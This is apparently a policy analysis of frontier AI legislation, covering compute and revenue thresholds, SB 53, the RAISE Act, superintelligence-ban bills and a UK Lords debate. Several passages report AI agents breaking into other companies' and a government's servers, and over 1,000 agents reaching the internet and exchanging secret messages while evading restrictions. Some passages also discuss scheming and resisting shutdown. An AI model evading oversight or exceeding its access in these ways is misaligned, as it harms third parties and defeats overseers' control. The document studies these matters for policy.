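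California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has two tiers of requirements, both limited to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Any company that trains one with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results and protects unreleased weights. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

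"Catastrophic risk" here requires a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A scheme like Australia's Robodebt, which used income averaging to claim more than a billion dollars in false debts, could not meet this definition because income averaging involves none of these kinds of conduct.

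The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers during a test and hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report the break-in. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no duty to report near misses. This is a serious gap, because several of the unauthorised agent actions that developers disclosed in 2026 were near misses.

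New York started with a stricter bill. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced most of it with California's language, and she signed the final version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of revenue. A new office in the state's financial regulator can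 write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's main addition, an annual independent audit. The auditor must check whether a large developer has complied, explain every deviation and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish the report with any redactions. The disclosure statement and whistleblower rules start in 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

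South Korea's compute threshold matches the American one, but Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must also be state of the art and capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. If a model meets all three criteria, its developer must have a group independent of its development and marketing teams assess the risks, and must update the assessments every quarter. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reported that in January the government believed no existing model anywhere qualified. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,300. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) says that during the grace period officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life.

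### Proposals in Congress

No federal law sets a threshold for frontier models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its full duties would apply above the same thresholds as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and lighter duties would apply to developers earning at least $50 million. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits by licensed private organisations. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the draft does not require government approval before a model is released.

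Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the federal draft the best federal framework proposed at the time, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the state has no explicit power to regulate auditors. Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being undemanding. Under the federal draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates advanced models, could license auditors, revoke their licences and set minimum standards for audits. But it isn't clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate.

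Bullock nevertheless opposes the draft as written because of its effect on state law. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This wording covers all AI models, although the American Action Forum describes it as a limit on state rules for frontier models. A state law requiring developers to test benefit-scoring models for bias before release might therefore be unenforceable, even though the draft's own safety duties would not apply to those models. The draft exempts generally applicable laws and activities after deployment, but it is uncertain how courts would interpret the rest. Limiting preemption to models above the threshold for the federal duties would avoid the problem.

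By December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

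The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Limiting compute, as California's SB 27 would do for research, is not enough, because better training methods can improve a model without more compute. The regulator would need a measure of capability and a permitted rate of increase. Suppose it used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and a rule allowing one doubling every eight months would cut this to about 2.8 times. But a developer might comply on software tasks while its models improved much faster at biology. The regulator would also have to decide whether to measure models when training ends or at release, since a limit on releases alone would not restrict internal research.

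Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. If the limit on growth were delayed that long too, and horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold before the limit took effect.

### Where compute misjudges a model

Compute can overstate the danger of a large but narrow model. Suppose the weather service trained a much larger forecasting model using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would exceed every compute figure in the table, but it couldn't write malware or evade its operators. California, New York and Illinois would exclude it because it can't be adapted to a wide range of tasks and so is not a foundation model. The EU would exclude it because only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act. South Korea's three criteria don't mention generality, so it is less clear whether its law would exclude a state-of-the-art weather model with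 large effects on public safety.

These exclusions depend on the same vague words about generality that make the protein model ESM3 hard to classify. In the American states, they could also exempt an equally large protein-design model, however dangerous it was. President Biden's revoked order avoided this by setting a separate threshold for biological models.

The opposite mistake is to miss a small model that is very capable. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

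6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that in California's, yet it roughly matched the leading American models of the time on many standard tests. Third-party estimates also put models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below 10²⁶ operations, according to Schwab and colleagues. This doesn't show that such models are dangerous, but the American state laws would not require their developers to find out.

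Distillation makes the problem worse. If a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens generated by a frontier model, the training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below every figure in the table, however much compute went into the frontier model. New York's original bill covered distilled models if their final training run cost more than $5 million in compute. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, this run costs about $2.5 million, so the bill would not have covered it. The final act has no such clause (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

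Better training methods gradually make any fixed compute threshold less reliable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 10²⁵ after about 27 months. As chips get cheaper, more developers will also pass 10²⁶ with models that are no longer remarkable. A threshold can therefore become too high to catch dangerous models and too low to exclude ordinary ones at the same time, and changing the number cannot correct both problems.

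SB 53 also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would pass the threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model seems to stay outside the law, because the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. South Korea is stricter, since a firm that substantially modifies a high-performance model can take on the original developer's duties.

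None of the five compute figures includes the computation used to run a finished model. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ for the 400-billion-parameter model. That is more than the insurer's regression needed for its entire training. A model that reasons at length may produce many thousands of tokens before it answers, and a user can also pay for many attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

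1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Running a model repeatedly usually improves its chance of success by less than it would if the attempts were independent, because real attempts often fail for the same reason. Repetition also helps only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see when an attempt has worked, so a model below the threshold could be quite dangerous to someone's network if its user had enough money to run it many times.

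### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, failed partly because of an argument about small models. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some expensive modifications of them. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

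Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and would have applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

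Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Supporters had wanted a high threshold so that start-ups and universities would not face the same duties as the largest companies. They also thought it made sense to start with the most powerful models, which they considered the most likely source of new catastrophic risks.

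Newsom was right that a small specialised model can be dangerous, as the biological models show. But that is a reason to add another rule for small models, and SB 1047 would not have prevented that. The veto left both large and small models without the bill's safeguards. His point about high-risk settings holds for unfair benefit decisions but not for cyberattacks, because the attacker chooses the setting.

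Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and its legislative findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. New York similarly dropped its ban on risky releases but kept the 10²⁶ threshold, and both states accepted compute as an imperfect proxy once the duties attached to it were light.

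### Revenue, tested capability and designation

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes. The department must consider how simple it is to determine whether the law applies, whether a developer can know this in advance, and whether outsiders can verify it. Only the legislature can change SB 53's threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

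Compute meets the first two criteria well. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that, according to the AI Act's recitals, providers should know before they finish training whether they will exceed the limit, because large training runs take considerable planning. Verification is harder because the exact number of operations is in the developer's own records, so outsiders usually have to estimate it.

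Revenue is easier to verify because companies keep audited accounts, and a revenue test spares small firms and universities the cost of the fuller duties. However, revenue reflects a developer's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. A research company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. Under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties, and under the Great American AI Act draft it would have neither tier's duties. The test also lags when a company grows quickly. A developer with $400 million in revenue in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not have California's fuller duties until 2028. A revenue test works best as California uses it, with compute determining whether the law applies and revenue then determining how much a developer must do.

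Training cost, which SB 1047 and New York's first bill used alongside compute, also has the weakness that it depends on chip prices. At the price in the distillation example, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so a model at the compute limit also exceeds a $100 million threshold. If the price halved, an equally capable model would cost about $70 million and fall outside the law.

A threshold based on tested capability comes closest to what legislators care about. A small distilled model that can find serious security holes would meet it, while a huge weather model would not. But a developer can't be sure of a model's score until it has trained the model, and the score may change with the software used around the model. Tests also go out of date quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 did within months. A statute that named a test would soon need amending, and it would encourage developers to train for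 that test. A regulator could keep the tests current and partly secret if it had the staff.

Official designation lets a regulator include a model that passes no numerical threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the Act already covers. In South Korea, ten members of parliament proposed in August letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. In November, the national AI strategy committee decided to prioritize amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws over writing new ones, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

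Designation is flexible, but a developer may not anticipate it, and officials can misuse it. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration singled out a model in a similar way, using export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone to avoid breaking the order. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified the order, but criticises the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. A statute could require officials to publish criteria, give reasons and allow a quick appeal, while still letting them act immediately in an emergency.

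These thresholds work better together than alone. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should be used as an initial filter to identify models for closer examination, and should not alone determine what precautions they need. The EU's rules come closest to this. Compute creates a presumption that evidence about capabilities can rebut, and regulators can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold. The American state laws also combine compute with capability, but they let each large developer define the dangerous capabilities and decide how to respond to them. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies in California with a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

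## Proposals to ban superintelligence and keep narrow AI

A mistake in a ban on superintelligence is more serious than a badly set compute threshold, which leads some developers to write unnecessary reports and lets others avoid writing useful ones. If the ban defines superintelligence too broadly, people could go to prison for making ordinary software, and if it defines it too narrowly, a developer could legally build superintelligence. Supporters of a ban often want to keep narrow AI, particularly in medicine, so they need a definition that reliably separates it from superintelligence.

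Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September 2026. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement for a halt led by the United States and China. An earlier Senate bill, S.2938, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence but provides for testing advanced AI rather than banning it. None of the four proposals is in force.

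### The Sanders-Casar bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the US government.

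The introduced bill seems to set a higher threshold than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first definition as AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reports that AI must exceed human ability to be covered. The difference is large because AI that only matches people is usually called AGI, and the summary's wording would ban that too. Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Axios, 2026). If Astra did qualify, the summary's wording would have banned it. Under the higher threshold, a court would have to decide which tasks to count and whether Astra beat people at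 most of them.

The second definition avoids that measurement but creates another problem. Nobody can safely test whether AI could disempower humanity by letting it try, so a prosecutor would have to argue from lesser abilities. The bill therefore also bans AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason reports is one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits on the bill's list. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five:

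- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- hacking into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability the ban would cover.

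An AI system can have any of these traits without being general. A program that can only play poker deceives people whenever it bluffs. If the welfare agency automated the monthly refit of its fraud-scoring model, the system would change its own weights, which is a kind of self-modification. Whether such programs are legal depends on how a court reads the words "could lead to". It might treat them as a separate condition, in which case the poker program would be legal because bluffing at poker will not lead to superintelligence. Or it might decide that Congress, by listing deception, had already determined that deception could lead to superintelligence, in which case the program would be illegal. The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for narrow AI that would resolve this.

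The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which Stan reports means those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The compute threshold is consistent with this, since it is roughly ten times the compute used to train the protein model ESM3. However, the threshold applies regardless of how general a system is, so work on a weather model trained with that much compute would also have to pause.

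Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A programmer who misjudged an ambiguous definition might therefore be at risk without meaning to build anything forbidden.

### ControlAI's bill for the UK

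ControlAI wrote its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities, namely the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. It never compares AI with human intelligence.

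A court applying this definition would not have to choose between tests of AGI, but the definition could cover narrow programs, because software can defeat the police without being generally intelligent. A computer worm that adapted to each network and shut down emergency communications might well qualify. So might an adaptive jamming system that the British armed forces had bought for use against an enemy. Few people would object to banning the worm, but the bill also binds the Crown, so it could ban narrow tools that the state wants to keep.

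The bill also controls precursors, including computing power. The government could require suppliers of AI chips or cloud computing to record who uses their capacity, how much they use and, where known, what for. If the welfare agency rented AI chips from such a supplier to train its fraud-scoring model, the agency's name would go into a register.

The draft then lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An AI system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction. This condition excludes protein models, because a scientist has to choose the target and do everything that follows, but it doesn't exclude an automated trading program that controls large sums by itself. Under the bill, work designed to materially improve a precursor skill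 counts as facilitating superintelligence, for which the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The trading firm would have a good argument that a skill is a precursor only if getting better at it is a reasonable sign that superintelligence is near, but it might have to make that argument in a criminal court.

ControlAI's third kind of precursor is AI that carries out AI research with "material autonomy". The welfare agency's data agent could fall into this category. If an official asks it to look for signs of fraud, it might decide by itself to train a scoring model, choose the inputs and test the result. Read literally, this is AI designing, training and testing AI without anyone approving the method. The agency's best defence is that the bill covers only objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, which a fraud score would not. The agency could also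 tell the agent to get approval before training anything.

The draft bill has no compute threshold and no exemption for narrow AI. When ministers prescribe precautions for developers, they must explain why these go no further than the threat requires, and they must keep the burden proportionate to the risk. Those duties limit future regulations but not the offences in the bill. Because of a drafting error, the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

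### A testing scheme and a draft treaty

The word "superintelligence" has much less legal effect under S.2938. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the term means AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, outperform humans across domains, and potentially modify itself to get round human control. The main duties depend instead on compute. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to develop a system for commerce would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released the system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

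The programme would test for dangers such as scheming, which means hiding capabilities from people or subverting their oversight. According to Congress.wiki, which reproduces the bill's text, it would also help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence and would propose ways to manage that, including nationalisation. This is a sensible use for an imprecise term, because officials can study whether superintelligence is approaching without knowing exactly where it begins. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on unapproved deployment would not stop a company from using a new model in its own research.

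MIRI's technical governance team published its draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a definition that closely resembles the second one in the Sanders-Casar bill. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for post-training, and require monitoring of runs from 10²² upwards, so that the ban doesn't depend on anyone recognising a superintelligence in time. Countries would track AI chips to enforce these limits. The treaty would also prohibit research into more efficient training methods, because they would let developers build better models within the same limits.

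The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill and a hundredth of the one in S.2938. Training DeepSeek's V3, a fairly cheap model from December 2024, took more than three times that much computation. The treaty's drafters accept that a limit this low could also stop useful narrow systems, so they would let the international authority approve larger runs in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Training a model like ESM3, which took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the limit by 7% and need this approval. For protein models, case-by-case permission is better than a blanket exemption because inspectors can ask whether a model would help someone design a toxin.

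### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, bases his proposal on the difference between narrow and general systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes the strictest rules only for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system weak in all three would need no special permission, and one strong in a single property might need approval for some uses. If a system were strong in two, its developer would have to register it before training and get independent audits before release. If it were strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began, and the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level.

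Aguirre would add absolute limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. A model running at the second limit would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform as many operations as the first limit allows for training.

This approach is attractive because developers can avoid the strictest rules by giving up any one of the three properties. A medical system could be highly intelligent and autonomous as long as it was narrow. But someone must decide what "high" means for each property, and the customer often controls how autonomous the system is. If an official approves every step that the data agent takes, the system is high in generality and intelligence but not in autonomy. If the agency lets the same model work overnight unsupervised, it is high in all three. Regulators would have to classify a model by what customers can readily turn it into.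 The Sanders-Casar summary does this for capabilities by including AI that someone could "easily" modify. That clause suits the distinction well, since a few lines of software can turn a chatbot into an agent but cannot give a fraud-scoring model the ability to write software.

### Three systems under five tests

The fraud-scoring model took about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train. The protein-structure model is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind trained for about eleven days on 128 processor cores, each capable of roughly 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. Even at full speed they could have done only

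128 × (6 × 10¹³) × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations

The third system is a frontier agent that writes software, runs AI experiments and can break into computers. Suppose its model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Proposal | Fraud-scoring model | AlphaFold 2 | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Legal, unless automatic refitting counts as self-modification | Probably legal, unless its predictions count as help with weapons | Probably illegal because of its precursor traits |
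| ControlAI's UK bill | Legal | Legal, because it cannot act independently | Legal to run unless it could defeat the authorities; improving its hacking could be a crime |
| S.2938 | Not covered | Not covered | Government testing, with no release until the developer complies |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Far below the limits | Just below the level for monitoring | Training prohibited, at 500 times the limit |
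| Aguirre's test | No special permission | Strong in one property, so few restrictions | Strictest rules, but within the absolute limit |

The fraud-scoring model is easy to classify under all five proposals, apart from the loose wording on self-modification. AlphaFold 2 is nearly as easy, but the Sanders-Casar provision on weapons would be much more likely to cover a model that designs new proteins instead of predicting the shapes of known ones.

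The proposals differ most in how they treat the agent. ControlAI's bill would mainly freeze progress. It bans running an AI only if the AI is a superintelligence, but it presumes that any work that materially improves a precursor skill creates a substantial risk of developing one. Hacking is a precursor skill, and better general models are usually better at it, so almost every new frontier model would trigger the presumption. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer unreasonably disregarded the risk. The Sanders-Casar bill is harsher because it prohibits possession, so it covers models that companies finished long ago.

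### Does the American ban cover current models?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. The evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. METR estimated that AI doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic. People could dispute whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but Schlangen notes that the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in this way.

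The sponsors might not regard this as a flaw, because they believe present systems are already dangerous. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI broke into other companies' systems. It also describes an incident, which OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 of the company's agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while evading its restrictions. The sponsors add that AI has helped to create new viruses, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have not acted on promises to stop if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, told Cappelletti that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

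These incidents are good evidence for controlling existing agents, but they don't show that the agents exceed people at most tasks or could overthrow a government. They support the ban on precursors much better than the ban on superintelligence. Schlangen is therefore right about the text, and the bill's title understates how much it would prohibit. If the sponsors want to withdraw current models, they should say so in the title and defend that policy.

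The precursor ban is also hard to reconcile with the plan for charters. The pause is temporary, and companies could later get permission to build advanced AI, but a model with a precursor trait would remain illegal. The new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could in principle resolve this conflict. But a model uses much the same abilities to find security holes as it does to write and correct software, and its programming skill also applies to AI research. A company might therefore be unable to remove the forbidden abilities without ruining the product.

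In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI). He thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. Reason reports that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

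Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of superintelligence who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also favours regulating self-improvement. He expects AI to take over any research task that people can specify, leaving them the hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. He considers this human bottleneck useful because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the process. Full self-improvement could remove the bottleneck, so he argues that this "closed-loop process" is a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

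A rule of this kind would pose very little risk to narrow tools, since a fraud-scoring model contributes nothing to the design of its successor. Enforcement would be harder, because a company could have a person approve whatever the AI suggests. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this. For skills such as hacking, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". For automated research, though, it requires only that a person specify or approve the plan before each important stage, not that the person understand it. Adding that requirement would close the most obvious loophole.

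### Lost benefits

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of more advanced AI. Supporters of a ban may also see potential benefits. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, told Cappelletti that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and objected to taking the gamble.

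How many of AI's benefits would be lost under a ban depends on whether they come from narrow or general systems. AlphaFold transformed the study of protein structure without being general, and all five proposals would allow tools like it. General-purpose models are harder to replace. An agency could use separate narrow programs to clean its records, score claims and translate letters, but each would need its own developers and data. One general-purpose model can do all of this and also explain a court ruling. A set of narrow tools would also have difficulty with research problems that combine several fields.

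The proposals would also sacrifice different benefits. MIRI's treaty is meant to keep current, safe applications available, so people would mainly lose future improvements. The ban on possession in the Sanders-Casar bill could take away models that people already use at work. Castro's objection is therefore strongest against that provision. It is weaker against a ban limited to AI that could overpower governments, because the benefits of such a system are speculative and people might not be able to undo a disaster.

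A domestic ban might also shift the benefits and dangers to other countries. The Sanders-Casar bill would make an international ban American policy, and ControlAI's bill would require ministers to seek one. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry still object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

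### The House of Lords debates

British peers discussed the same problem before any of these bills except S.2938 had reached a legislature. In a debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). It was the second debate on the subject within a month, and peers had also raised it in questions to ministers that Monday.

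The Bishop of Hereford distinguished "focused tools" from an intelligence that could think for itself, set its own goals and act independently. He welcomed AI in diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, but supported a moratorium on the second kind. His distinction rested on agency, which a general-purpose model could have or lack depending on the software around it. Baroness Neville-Jones distinguished researchers from companies that use AI for a narrower purpose, such as improving a product. She called the companies "a different kettle of fish" but still wanted them to report what they were doing and submit to audits.

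Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, used Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and cited AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI that already existed. This is a reason not to define superintelligence by performance alone, since that definition would include AlphaFold. He approved of leaving narrow AI to regulators in each field, such as the medicines regulator for healthcare, but wanted a consultation on general AI and on giving the AI Security Institute legal power to test models. He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham worried that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or a terrorist group develop superintelligence first.

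Lord Hunt cited the 14-day limit on human embryo experiments as a precedent. A committee under Mary Warnock proposed it in the 1980s, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days, so Parliament could set the limit before anyone was able to break it. The comparison supports acting early, but Warnock's rule also worked because days are easy to count. No existing definition of superintelligence gives developers or courts such a simple measure, which is why MIRI's drafters used compute instead.

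Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra did not commit to a moratorium. She said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use because they best understand the risks in their own fields. On advanced AI, she cited the AI Security Institute's work on AI that might evade human control and its testing of more than 30 models with developers. She added that the government was prepared to take further action, but she would not speculate about legislation.

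Her approach suits the fraud-scoring model but comes too late for a system that does damage during testing. Lord Clement-Jones made a stronger version of this objection earlier in the debate, arguing that regulators cannot control the use of something more intelligent than they are "just sector by sector". The institute's tests take place outside that framework, but they depend on voluntary agreements with the companies, as Lord Tarassenko pointed out.

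## General-purpose models that do data analysis

Baroness Lloyd described to the House of Lords an approach in which the regulator in each field handles ordinary systems and an institute tests advanced models. The welfare agency's data agent belongs under both. It does clerical work, but its general-purpose model can also look for security holes, and in June 2026 an OpenAI agent with an ordinary research task broke into an Australian government server. Lawmakers could classify such an agent by the job it does, the model it runs on, or what it has access to. EU law classifies by job and by model, and these two classifications put duties on different organisations.

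### How a data agent works

A language model only produces text. To turn it into a data analyst, a developer adds software that runs any program the model writes and shows the model the result. The agent then works in a cycle:

1. The model reads the request and asks to see the files.
2. It writes a short program for the next step of the analysis.
3. The added software runs the program and returns the output or an error message.
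4. The model reads what came back and decides whether to correct the program, take another step or write the report.

Suppose an official asks the data agent to clean the two million claim records and look for signs of fraud. The agent prints the column names and twenty rows, and finds that some clerks wrote the day first and others the month first. It writes a program to convert the dates to one format. The program stops at a claim dated 31 February, so the agent changes the program to set aside impossible dates and runs it again. It then removes duplicates, compares the number of claims before and after as a check, trains a scoring model on past investigations and drafts its report.

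This cycle catches mistakes that cause an error message or an odd-looking total, but it can easily miss others. If 60,000 claims have no entry for income and the agent fills the gaps with zeros, every later program will run smoothly and do its arithmetic correctly, as Robodebt's software did, but 60,000 families will seem to have no earnings.

Small risks of error also add up over a long analysis. If an analysis has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole analysis is right is

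0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

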